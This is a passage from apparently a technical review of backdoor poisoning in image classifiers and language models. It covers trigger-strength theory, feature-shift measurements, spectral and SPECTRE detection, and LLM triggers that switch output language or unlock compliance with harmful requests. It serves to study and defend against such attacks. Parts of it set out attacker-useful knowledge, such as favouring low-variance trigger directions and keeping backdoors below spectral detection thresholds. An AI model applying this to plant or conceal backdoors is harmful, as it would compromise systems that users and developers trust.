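*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* trains linear classifiers on the mixture introduced earlier, with target mean μ, source mean −μ and trigger αv. Both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ. Poisoned samples make up a share φ of the whole training set, so with classes of equal size, φ = 5% corresponds to ε = 9.1%. The classifier predicts the target class when its output θ·x is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights.

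The learned weight on the trigger is θ·v. For the squared loss, when the numbers of features and samples are both large, it is

θ·v = aα / (b + cα²)

with

a = τφq_v[1 + 2τ(1 − φ)q_μ]

b = 1 + τq_μ

c = τφq_v[1 + τ(1 − φ)q_μ]

Here q_v = vᵀ(γI + τΣ)⁻¹v, and q_μ is the same expression with μ in place of v. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when samples greatly outnumber features. The formula assumes that v has almost no overlap with μ, even after multiplication by powers of Σ, as is typical for a random direction in high dimensions.

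The weight rises with α until α = √(b/c), then falls towards zero. When φ is small and v is an eigenvector of Σ, the peak is close to where φα² equals the variance along v plus γ/τ. At that point, the trigger contributes about as much to the average squared value along v as ordinary variation does.

For example, let Σ be the identity, ‖μ‖ = 1 and φ = 5%, with a negligible penalty and many more samples than features. The weight is then 0.145α/(2 + 0.0975α²), which peaks at α ≈ 4.5.

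| Training trigger α | Learned weight on v | Output change from the training trigger | Mean output with a test trigger of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.41 | −0.17 |

The last column is the average output for source samples carrying a trigger of strength 4.5 at test time. It is positive only for the classifier trained at 4.5. Training with a trigger of strength 20 produces a worse backdoor for this test trigger because the learned weight is less than half as large.

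The weight falls as α grows because a stronger trigger needs less weight to produce the desired output. Under the squared loss, the output for poisoned samples should be 1, and at α = 20 a weight of 0.07 already raises it by 1.41. Under losses such as the logistic loss, once a strong trigger puts the poisoned samples well on the target side, their loss is nearly flat and training stops increasing the weight. For the logistic loss, the weight falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant.

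The fall is in the weight per unit of trigger. If the attacker uses the same strength in training and testing, the change in output keeps rising with α, as the third column shows, but levels off below 1.49. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* keeps the test trigger fixed because practical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign, often apply only at test time. In this model, the amplification that Tran and colleagues described is limited because training increases the response to the trigger only as far as needed to fit the labels.

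Clean accuracy also rises with α. Poisoned samples with a weak trigger look like ordinary source samples with the wrong label, and they pull the classifier away from μ. When the trigger is strong, the classifier can use it to fit the wrong labels without losing much accuracy on clean data.

### Low-variance trigger directions

The formula depends on the trigger's direction only through q_v, and the learned weight always increases with q_v. The weight is largest when v is the direction in which the data vary least. In the numerical example, raising the standard deviation along v from 1 to 3 cuts the weight at α = 4.5 from 0.16 to 0.03. This happens because weight on a direction with more variance adds more noise to the classifier's output on clean samples.

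When a defender applies the spectral method of Tran and colleagues to the inputs, the top singular vector is most likely to miss a shift in the directions that suit the attacker best. Whitening helps in this case.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* checks the theory on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles. The training set has about 9,600 images with 3,072 pixel values each. The trigger is a 2×2 patch in one corner, and at the test strength of 0.5 it raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14. Over 25 runs with φ = 5%, logistic regression shows the predicted peak in attack success and the rise in clean accuracy as the training strength goes from 0 to 1.5. Gaussian data with the same means and covariance give closely matching curves.

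A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, shows the same pattern. In a separate experiment, the trigger was one of 20 natural axes of the image covariance, with strength 0.5 in both training and testing, and the attack worked best along the axes with little variance. These results suggest the trends extend beyond linear models. However, the experiments measured only the network's predictions, not how far apart the poisoned and clean samples were in its hidden layers.

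Other theoretical work also finds that quiet directions favour the attacker. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, describe an earlier proof that the direction of smallest variance is the most effective for normally distributed data. They also prove that one poisoned sample can be enough. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, suppose that all n clean samples have length at most R and that the cosine between the poisoned sample and each of them is at most t in size. The poisoned sample then needs a length greater than

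½(ntR + √(n²t²R² + 4/C))

where C is the weight of the data relative to the penalty. If the clean data don't vary at all along the trigger, t is zero and the required length is 1/√C, however many clean samples there are. If t is above zero, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to n. The guarantee also allows a very strong trigger at test time, and Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether a defender could spot either the sample or the trigger.

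### Adding a feature that training can adjust

A linear classifier can only reweight its inputs. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, add the simplest nonlinear feature and still obtain exact formulas. Their model, a quadratic neuron, computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The unit projects the input onto a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. The data come from the same kind of Gaussian mixture, and training minimises the squared loss on unlimited data. The attacker poisons a share π of the source class, so ε = π/(1 + π) when the classes are equally large. Seddik and Seddik label the target class −1, but the signs are reversed here so that its label is 1, as in the linear model above.

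After whitening, the class mean μ has length S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and v has length T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so a trigger of strength α has length αT. The main results assume that v and μ are at right angles after whitening, so that a clean classifier does not respond to the trigger.

Without feature learning, β is zero and the classifier is linear. Poisoning then gives w a component along the trigger proportional to πα. A triggered test input contains α units of the trigger, so its output changes in proportion to πα². When poison is rare, the attack success rate is

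Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × e/(e + 2)), with e = πα²T²

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To hold the success rate constant, the attacker must keep e constant, so the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong.

With feature learning, Seddik and Seddik set u to

u = Σ⁻¹v / √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Among all directions in which clean samples of a class have variance 1, this one responds most strongly to the trigger. It has the same form as the discriminant direction that SCAn computes, with the trigger in place of the mean shift. On poisoned samples, (u·x)² is larger by about α²T², so fitting the labels gives β a value proportional to πα²T². For a triggered test input, the unit multiplies β by another factor of about α²T², so the output changes in proportion to πα⁴T⁴.

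The formula for the success rate is the same, except that E/(E + 4) replaces e/(e + 2), where E = πα⁴T⁴. The required trigger strength now scales as π^(−1/4), so with a hundredth as much poisoned data, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. The squared feature contributes more than the linear part once αT exceeds √2. In both versions of the model, poisoning does not change clean accuracy to first order in π.

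Seddik and Seddik fix the direction u by definition, so they also tested whether training would find it. With S = 1.5, π = 10% and equal noise in every direction, they trained all the parameters together on the exact average loss. The learned direction had a cosine of 0.95 with the ideal one at αT = 4 and 0.64 at αT = 16. A partial match can be enough, because the squared feature dominates if the cosine is above roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.32 at π = 1% and 0.10 at π = 0.01%. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the trigger, so a unit that stays at its random starting direction adds almost nothing.

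### How far the experiments support the scaling

Seddik and Seddik tested the two exponents on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10). They varied π from 1% to 36% and found the trigger strengths that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. The fitted exponents were about −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and −1/2 for the linear model. For the image sets, however, they drew the training samples from Gaussians with the same means and covariance as the images, so the agreement confirms the algebra on realistic covariances but does not test the Gaussian assumption.

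The reported success rates differ widely between the two models.

| Data | π | α | Success, quadratic neuron | Success, linear model | Clean accuracy, quadratic / linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (3 and 8) | 1% | 1 | 97% | 15% | 97% / 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover and coat) | 1% | 1 | 95% | 7% | 97% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10 (ship and bird) | 1% | 3 | 97% | 28% | 72% / 66% |

The last column shows that the two models' clean accuracy on MNIST differs by 12 percentage points. In the theory, the squared feature has no effect without poison, so their clean accuracy should be nearly the same. The models must therefore differ in some way that the theory leaves out, which may also account for part of the gap in attack success.

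A test with neural networks gives more general support. On all four datasets and at every poison fraction, networks could be backdoored with a weaker trigger when their features were free to change during training than when they stayed almost fixed.

If v is a natural axis with variance s², Seddik and Seddik's formula gives T = 1/s, so T is largest, and a trigger takes the least effort, where the data vary least. But they also write that a trigger takes less effort along a direction of large variance, because T is large there. The formula agrees with the result for linear classifiers in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. In the experiments, the trigger lay along the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest choice for the attacker.

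They present the π^(−1/4) law as a possible explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found in language models. The law explains only part of that finding, because with a fixed number of poisoned samples, a 43-fold increase in clean data would still require a trigger 2.6 times as strong. A linear model would require one 6.6 times as strong.

### Backdoors too weak to show in the inputs

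Poisoned samples add variance ε(1 − ε)δ² to the target class along the shift. In this model, δ² is α²T² + 4S² in whitened inputs, so when poison is rare and the trigger is strong, the added variance is close to πα²T². The same quantity, e, determines whether the attack on a linear classifier succeeds. An attacker therefore cannot make a linear backdoor less visible in whitened inputs without weakening it.

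Feature learning breaks this link because the attack then depends on πα⁴T⁴. The attacker can hold that quantity constant while reducing πα²T² by using a smaller share of poison and a stronger trigger. The table shows values calculated from the exact formulas of Seddik and Seddik for 50 poisoned samples, with S = 1.5 and a success rate of 90%. The last column is the spiked threshold √(d/n) for 3,072 inputs, below which no eigenvalue separates from the noise.

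| Clean samples per class | π | αT, linear | αT, feature learning | Added variance, linear | Added variance, feature learning | Smallest visible variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 25 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 79 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | 0.01% | 251 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In every row, the linear attack is easy to see in the inputs, but the attack on the feature-learning model is not. This suggests that a network can learn a backdoor whose trigger is too weak to show in the spectrum of its inputs, which fits the failure of Tran and colleagues' method on raw images.

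The conclusion is an inference from the two sets of formulas combined, and no experiment has tested it directly. It also assumes that the quadratic neuron learns from unlimited data while the defender in the last column has a finite sample. A network trained on the same finite sample would have to find the trigger's direction through the same noise, which could raise the strength it needs. With 5,000 clean samples, the margin is small enough for this to matter. In unwhitened images, the top singular vector could miss even the linear attack.

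### Separation in a hidden feature and in the output

The quadratic neuron also shows how a network can separate poisoned samples from clean target samples in one layer and merge them in the next. In the first row of the table, the two groups lie 7.7 standard deviations apart on the hidden feature u·x. The formulas give a mean output of 0.75 for the poisoned samples and 0.69 for the clean target samples, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A defender who examined only the output would therefore see almost no difference between the groups.

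The last hidden layer of a deep network could resemble either case. Tran and colleagues found that their method worked on many of the later layers and, on average, removed the largest number of poisoned images at the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers). That would make sense if the trigger were already strong there and the groups merged only in the last layers.

Neither solvable model proves that this happens. The linear classifier has no hidden layer, so training cannot change how far apart its samples are. The quadratic neuron has a single hidden feature, and its large gap follows from setting u to the direction that responds most to the trigger. A deep network has many features, which must also distinguish the clean classes, and its training may stop at any stage of collapse. The size of Δ relative to the spread must therefore be measured in such a network.

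## The shift measured in trained networks

An ordinary backdoored network may not separate poisoned samples far enough for these methods to find them. Tran and colleagues published enough statistics on two attacks to check this against the theory. Later studies instead measured the displacement the trigger causes and tested whether it is nearly the same vector for every input.

### Pixels, lengths and the top singular vector

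Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned training images with the same label. They represented each image as a vector, once using its raw pixels and once using the network's features. For each vector they plotted three numbers: its length, its projection on a random direction, and its projection on the top singular vector.

The two groups did not separate in the pixels, but projecting their features on the top singular vector separated them clearly. The lengths of the feature vectors differed somewhat between the groups but overlapped substantially. Projecting on the random direction was not enough to separate the groups either, which is unsurprising because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically captures only about 1/64 of the length of Δ.

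### The size of the shift in two attacks

Stamped planes carry the label "bird" in the first attack, and stamped cars carry the label "cat" in the second. Tran and colleagues give these figures for each target class, with and without the poisoned images.

| Samples | Length of mean | Movement of mean | 1st singular value | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 78.75 | – | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
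| Birds and stamped planes | 78.86 | 6.19 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 89.41 | – | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and stamped cars | 89.69 | 7.34 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

If each class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the poisoned fraction ε is 1/11. Adding the poisoned images moves the class mean by εδ, so the mean shift δ is 11 times the movement in the table, or about 68 for the birds and 81 for the cats. This assumes that both rows for a class come from the same network.

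Squaring each singular value and dividing by the number of samples gives a variance. For the clean birds, the largest variance is 1,194²/5,000, or about 285. The same steps give the rest of this table.

| Quantity | Birds and planes | Cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift δ | 68 | 81 |
| Variance added along the shift, ε(1 − ε)δ² | 384 | 539 |
| Largest variance of the clean samples | 285 | 207 |
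| Largest variance with the poison included | 473 | 645 |
| δ required by Lemma 3.1 | 137 | 117 |

The top singular vector follows the shift if and only if the added variance exceeds λ − s². Both attacks meet this condition, and would do so even if the clean images did not vary along Δ, because the added variance is a third larger than the largest clean variance for the birds and 2.6 times as large for the cats. Neither attack meets the condition in Lemma 3.1, which requires a shift about twice as large for the birds and 1.4 times as large for the cats. The lemma therefore does not guarantee separation in either network, although the plots show the kind of separation it describes.

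The exact condition assumes that Δ lies along a principal axis of the within-group covariance. Even without that assumption, the largest within-group variance limits the angle between the top singular vector and Δ. If the within-group variance is at most 285 in every direction, the shift must account for at least 188 of the 473 for the birds. The top singular vector is then within 46° of Δ, and the two means are between 2.8 and 7.2 within-group standard deviations apart along it. For the cats, the angle is at most 26° and the means are between 5.1 and 7.8 standard deviations apart.

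The lengths of the means help explain why vector length is a poor detector. The bird mean moves by 6.19, but its length changes by only 0.1, so the shift is almost at right angles to the mean. The poisoned mean is therefore about 103 from the origin, compared with 79 for the clean mean. That difference is much smaller than δ, and variation among individual images in thousands of other directions can obscure it.

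### Checking the assumptions

Tran and colleagues do not say how many poisoned images they used for these figures, and they also ran attacks with 250. But 250 would be inconsistent with the figures, because the bird shift would then be about 130 and would add 767 to the variance along Δ, while the largest variance in any direction would be only 496. The figures require at least about 400 poisoned images for the birds and slightly more for the cats.

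The singular values also support the assumption that one network produced both rows. With poison, the second and third values for the birds are 1,207 and 1,130, close to the first and second values without poison, 1,194 and 1,116. The cats show the same pattern. The poison seems to have added a new direction with the largest singular value and moved the existing ones down a place, as a difference in means should. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely.

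A more important ambiguity is that Tran and colleagues describe the numbers in one place as singular values of the centred feature matrix, the reading used here, and in another as singular values of the covariance. If they were covariance values, the largest clean bird variance would be 1,194, and the shift's contribution of 384 might not be enough to turn the top singular vector. But the cat figures would then require the stamped cars to have a variance of at least 4,600 in some direction, more than four times the clean maximum, so the first reading is much more plausible.

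These measurements cover two attacks at one poison fraction. If the bird shift stayed at 68 with only 250 poisoned images, it would add about 210 to the variance, less than the largest clean variance of 285. The cat shift would add 296, still more than the corresponding clean variance of 207. But δ might change, because the network would learn its features from different data.

### Whether every input moves by the same vector

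The explanation also requires the trigger to shift every input's features by roughly the same vector. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kill it with FIRE* by trying to undo the shift.

They took 100 images with and without the trigger and averaged the displacement of their features at five depths in each network. They then subtracted this average from the features of triggered images and ran the remaining layers. If the trigger had shifted every image's features by exactly the same vector, this would restore the original features and prediction. They tested seven attacks on three combinations of dataset and network, with 10% of the training set poisoned.

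The table shows the accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images, measured against their true labels, for five of the attacks on an 18-layer network.

| Attack and trigger | No repair | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 5% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 79% | 92% |
| Blended (faint image over the whole picture) | 0% | 93% | 90% | 79% | 68% | 51% | 94% |
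| Bpp (coarser colours) | 0% | 1% | 83% | 86% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 4% | 13% | 7% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 91% |
| InputAware (different pattern for each image) | 3% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 22% | 88% | 91% |

Subtracting one vector at the best depth brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. The largest remaining gap was 13 points, for InputAware on traffic signs.

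Success after the first convolution is weak evidence about the effect of training. A convolution is linear, so a trigger that adds nearly the same pattern to the pixels of every image also adds nearly the same vector to the convolution's output. The WaNet result is more informative because a warp changes the pixels of each image differently. Subtraction fails until the second block, where accuracy jumps from 7% to 90%, so by that depth the network has turned varied pixel changes into nearly the same shift in the features. For InputAware, this happens only in the last block.

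Subtraction worked less well after the last block than after the one before it in 18 of the 21 combinations, all except the three InputAware networks. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger is a stable shift, before later layers discard the content of the image.

Complete neural collapse, the extreme case described earlier, shows why subtracting an average displacement is less effective in late layers. Every triggered image sits on the target-class mean, and displacements from two different source classes are 60° apart. Subtracting the average displacement over all source classes moves every triggered image to the mean of the other nine classes, so a triggered plane and a triggered car still have identical features. Each displacement nevertheless has a cosine of 0.75 with the average. A high cosine alone is therefore weak evidence for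 a common vector. Checking whether the subtraction restores the original labels is a stricter test.

The networks in the table are well short of this extreme, since accuracy after the last block is still between 51% and 88%. Stamped planes and stamped cars must keep much of what distinguished them, even though the network gives both the target label. When an attacker poisons images from many classes, the poisoned group can therefore consist of several smaller groups that have all moved in a similar way.

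This test measures the trigger displacement, not Δ. Ahlers and colleagues also estimate the direction without paired images, by subtracting the mean of some clean images from the mean of some poisoned ones. That estimate approximates the average displacement only if the two sets have a similar mix of original classes.

### Adding and removing the direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured the same average displacement in a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An additional class token collects information for the final prediction. The researchers studied publicly available models that others had backdoored, and averaged their results over the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%.

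Adding the average displacement to every token of clean images made the network classify 93.7% of the images as the target class, almost as many as the trigger itself (97.7%). Adding it to only the class token did so for 67.6%. Karayalçin and colleagues then edited the weights so that no layer could add anything along the direction of the displacement. This cut the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit failed for one attack, Blended on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

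The depth at which the direction appears depends more on the trigger than on the dataset. For an attack that adds a faint pattern specific to each image, the direction began to appear in the class token around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. For patch triggers and other fixed patterns, it appeared there later. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a faint pattern separately in each patch of the image, but that a fixed pattern requires different detectors at different positions.

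They also compared the trigger direction with the effect of adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image designed to change its predicted class. When such a change moved a triggered image out of the target class, the cosine between the resulting change in its features and the trigger direction was often below −0.5 in later layers, even when the image did not return to its original class. This may be partly because any image leaving the target class has to move away from it.

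In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used an 18-layer network backdoored with a patch trigger. They moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the average direction, scaling the distance for each image to the displacement that the trigger caused in that image. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% with no movement to 90% at 0.6 of that displacement and nearly 100% at the full displacement. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the results varied widely from image to image, so the images needed different amounts of movement to change class.

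### Estimating the displacement without the trigger

A defender without the trigger can still compute how far clean images would have to move to reach each class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* looks for the shortest single vector s that, when added to the last-layer features of every clean image, would send them all to class k. It minimises ½‖s‖² subject to

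(w_k − w_j)·(h(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every image x and every other class j, where w_k is the read-out vector of class k. For each j, only the image furthest on the wrong side matters, which leaves just nine constraints on CIFAR-10.

For the true target class, this vector closely resembled the average trigger displacement when the two were plotted against each other, feature by feature. It was also unusually short: across six attacks on CIFAR-10, its length was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average for all ten classes. The maximum possible with ten classes is 3. The next shortest vector was never more than 0.55 standard deviations below the average. In a clean network, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below.

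These results agree with the earlier argument that a trigger has to move an image across the boundary. They suggest that after backdoor training, one short shift is enough to move images from any other class into the target class. But the shortest vector is always a combination of the differences w_k − w_j. On CIFAR-10 it therefore lies in a subspace of at most nine of the last layer's 512 dimensions, and it can't be used to detect a mean shift outside that subspace.

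### Triggers in language models

A defender can't sort a language model's training data into a small set of classes, so researchers instead compare prompts with and without the trigger. Adding any unusual words changes a model's activations, so this comparison needs a further control. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. For each language, it compares the real trigger with ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word.

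Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in this family. The model favoured French after 98% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 12% when they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates French from English text along one direction in the activations. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer, but they mostly classified triggered prompts as English through the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end.

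The trigger's signal was still present in those layers. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt without a working trigger, the preference for French almost disappeared, whichever layer they changed. They conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the direction for French. But they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, which makes this conclusion uncertain. They also obtained usable results for only one trigger in one model.

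A probe for French is also different from a probe for the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) searches for the trigger itself in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but many of the best detectors had little influence on the output. Removing directions found in the attention and feed-forward parts rarely stopped the model from switching languages, while removing directions from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, could stop it. A direction that separates triggered from clean inputs therefore may not be the one through which the backdoor works.

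In chat models, the displacement can hide triggered prompts among ordinary ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moved the model's internal state away from its state for the untriggered prompt and towards its states for harmless prompts. This resembles the earlier two-feature example, in which a trigger moved planes by (8, 0), exactly onto the bird mean. Although the displacement is large, a defender who compares triggered prompts with harmless ones may find only a small gap.

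The language-model studies therefore support part of the image results. A trigger detectably changes the activations, and removing certain directions can disable it. However, the studies do not provide the three quantities needed to test the mixture conditions: the distance between clean and poisoned examples with the same kind of output, the spread within each group, and the poison fraction.

### What these measurements leave open about cause

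The shifts of 68 and 81 show that the groups were far apart, but not that the trigger caused the separation. Δ also includes the difference between the clean class means, so stamped planes could lie far from birds mainly because the network still represents them partly as planes. Checking this would require the mean features of unstamped planes in the same network, which Tran and colleagues do not report.

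Adding or removing a direction in a trained network's features shows that the direction affects predictions. However, any trigger that reliably changes the label must on average move features towards the target class, so adding that average shift to the features of clean images could be expected to change their labels too. The weight edit by Karayalçin and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it disabled most of the backdoors while barely reducing clean accuracy. But it explains how the network produces the target label, not why poisoned training samples lie apart from clean samples with the same label.

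The image studies also lack a control group of mislabelled images without a trigger. A network trained on 500 ordinary plane images labelled "bird" might place their features just as far from those of real birds.

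## Experiments that vary the poison fraction, the trigger and the class variance

Researchers can find out which term of the detection condition decides whether a method works by changing one term at a time, which they cannot do by measuring a single trained network. The top singular vector follows the shift when ε(1 − ε)δ² > λ − s², where λ is the largest within-group variance at right angles to the shift and s² is the within-group variance along it. Researchers can set the poison fraction ε directly. They can influence the shift's size δ and its direction through the trigger, and λ through the choice of classes. The two largest sets of such experiments date from 2018 and 2021 and used small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, so their numbers may not carry over to larger models.

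### Halving the amount of poison

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. In the bird attack from the opening example, their rule removed 77% of the 250 poisoned images (all but 57) and 99% of the 500 (all but 7). Over all 18 backdoors, it missed 116 of 4,500 poisoned images at the lower rate and 19 of 9,000 at the higher one.

The direction of this effect agrees with the theory. If δ stays the same, going from 500 poisoned images to 250 cuts the variance that the shift adds from 0.083δ² to 0.045δ². But δ may also have fallen, because the backdoors were weaker at the lower rate, and a network that has only partly learned the trigger may move the poisoned features less. With 250 images, six of the 18 backdoors had an attack success rate below 90%, and those six account for 113 of the 116 missed images.

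*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* allows a rough check on whether δ depends on ε. It compares networks trained with 5% and 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned, which on CIFAR-10 is about a third and about 3% of the images with the target label. When the poison fell from 5% to 0.3%, the ratio of the groups' spread to the gap between their means rose only from 0.57 to 0.63 for a patch trigger, and from 0.74 to 0.80 for a faint image blended over the whole picture. For these two attacks, the separation hardly depended on the amount of poison. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 5.9, although the attack success rate only fell from 100% to 99%. The ratios come from two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which preserve neighbours better than distances, so they are not measurements of δ/σ.

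Removal can work even when it is incomplete. After Tran and colleagues retrained on the remaining data, which still contained 57 poisoned bird images, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the trigger.

### When half the class is poisoned

Detection can get harder as the poison fraction grows. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of two training sets, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, by stamping a white square on images and relabelling them. Each result is an average over five networks. Detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.934 at 1% poison to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, while the attack success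 rate rose from 92% to 97%.

Most of the first fall comes from how the scores are compared. Tamang replaces each spectral score with its percentile among images with the same label, then compares images across all labels. If poisoned images make up the top third of their label, their percentiles run from 67 to 100, and many clean images with other labels outrank some of them. Even a perfect ranking within the target label would therefore give an AUROC below 1. The last column of the table gives this maximum AUROC, calculated from the class sizes.

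| Data | Share of training set poisoned | ε | Measured AUROC | AUROC of a perfect ranking within the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The spectral score was almost perfect at every rate on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10 it was close to the maximum until ε reached one half.

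The theory predicts the failure at 50%, which Tamang reports as unexplained. Squared scores cannot distinguish two groups of equal size. Examining the projections before squaring would test this explanation directly, but Tamang did not do so. Activation clustering also flagged nothing at 50%, but that was because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of its class.

### Merging two classes

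Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to raise the variance of the clean samples. They planted four backdoors that made the network classify cars as pets and four that made it classify pets as cars, each at two poison rates. Their rule removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted pets, and missed at most six when the target was cars.

The theory allows this, because two clean subgroups only prevent detection if they are far enough apart. Let γ be the distance between the mean features of cats and dogs. Since each makes up half of the clean class, the difference between them adds γ²/4 to the variance in that direction. Suppose that this direction is perpendicular to the trigger's shift and that the remaining variance is the same along both. The top singular vector then follows the shift if

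ε(1 − ε)δ² > (1 − ε)γ²/4

which simplifies to δ > γ/(2√ε). With ε = 9.1%, the shift must be at least 1.7 times the distance between cats and dogs, and with ε = 4.8%, at least 2.3 times.

Cats and dogs may well have been closer than that. They look alike, and once they share a label, training does little to separate them, as Chen and colleagues suggested for their merged digits. Tran and colleagues did not report the variance of the merged class, so it is unclear how much λ rose. Merging two very different classes, such as frogs and trucks, would have been a harder test.

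### How SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for cases where the shift lies in a direction of low variance. It takes the features of all samples with one label and an estimate of the amount of poison, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Projection.** Subtract the class mean and keep only the components along the top k singular vectors.
2. **Robust covariance and mean.** Split the samples into two halves, pair them off and subtract one member of each pair from the other. The differences have mean zero, so the covariance can be estimated before the mean is known. The estimator discards samples that lie extremely far out. It then searches for a quadratic function of the features that varies more than it would for Gaussian data with the same covariance, and discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function. It repeats this until no such function remains. A similar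 filter then estimates the mean.
3. **Whitening.** Use these estimates to rescale all the samples, including the discarded ones, so that clean samples have variance close to 1 in every direction.
4. **Scoring.** Give each sample a quantum entropy (QUE) score, which combines its squared projections on many directions.
5. **Removal.** Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

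The QUE score of a whitened sample h̃ is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction and tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. In effect, a natural axis with variance w receives the weight exp(α(w − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)). Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. The axis with the most variance then has a weight of about 55, an axis with half as much excess variance has 7.4, and an axis with variance 1 has a weight of 1. Setting α to zero weights all directions equally, which ranks samples by their distance from the mean. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts.

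SPECTRE also has to choose k without knowing which samples are poisoned. For each candidate k, it runs the steps above, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the samples that remain, and records the average QUE score. If the removed samples were the poisoned ones, the remaining covariance is clean and the poison stands out after whitening. The poison still affects the covariance if the removed samples were mostly clean, so whitening hides it. SPECTRE picks the k with the highest score. Across all the attacks, this choice removed 98.2% of the poison on average and at least 87.1%. Using the best k for each attack would have removed 98.6% on average. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed none of the poison in the worst case.

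The same comparison across labels identifies the target class. It was right for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

### Fewer images and more patterns

In the main experiment, the poisoned images show trucks, with one coloured pixel added and the label "deer". Hayase and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and the number of pixel patterns. When they used two or three patterns, each poisoned training image had only one, but the attacker used all of them together at test time.

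| Patterns | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by top singular vector | Removed by 2-means | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after top singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 | 88% |
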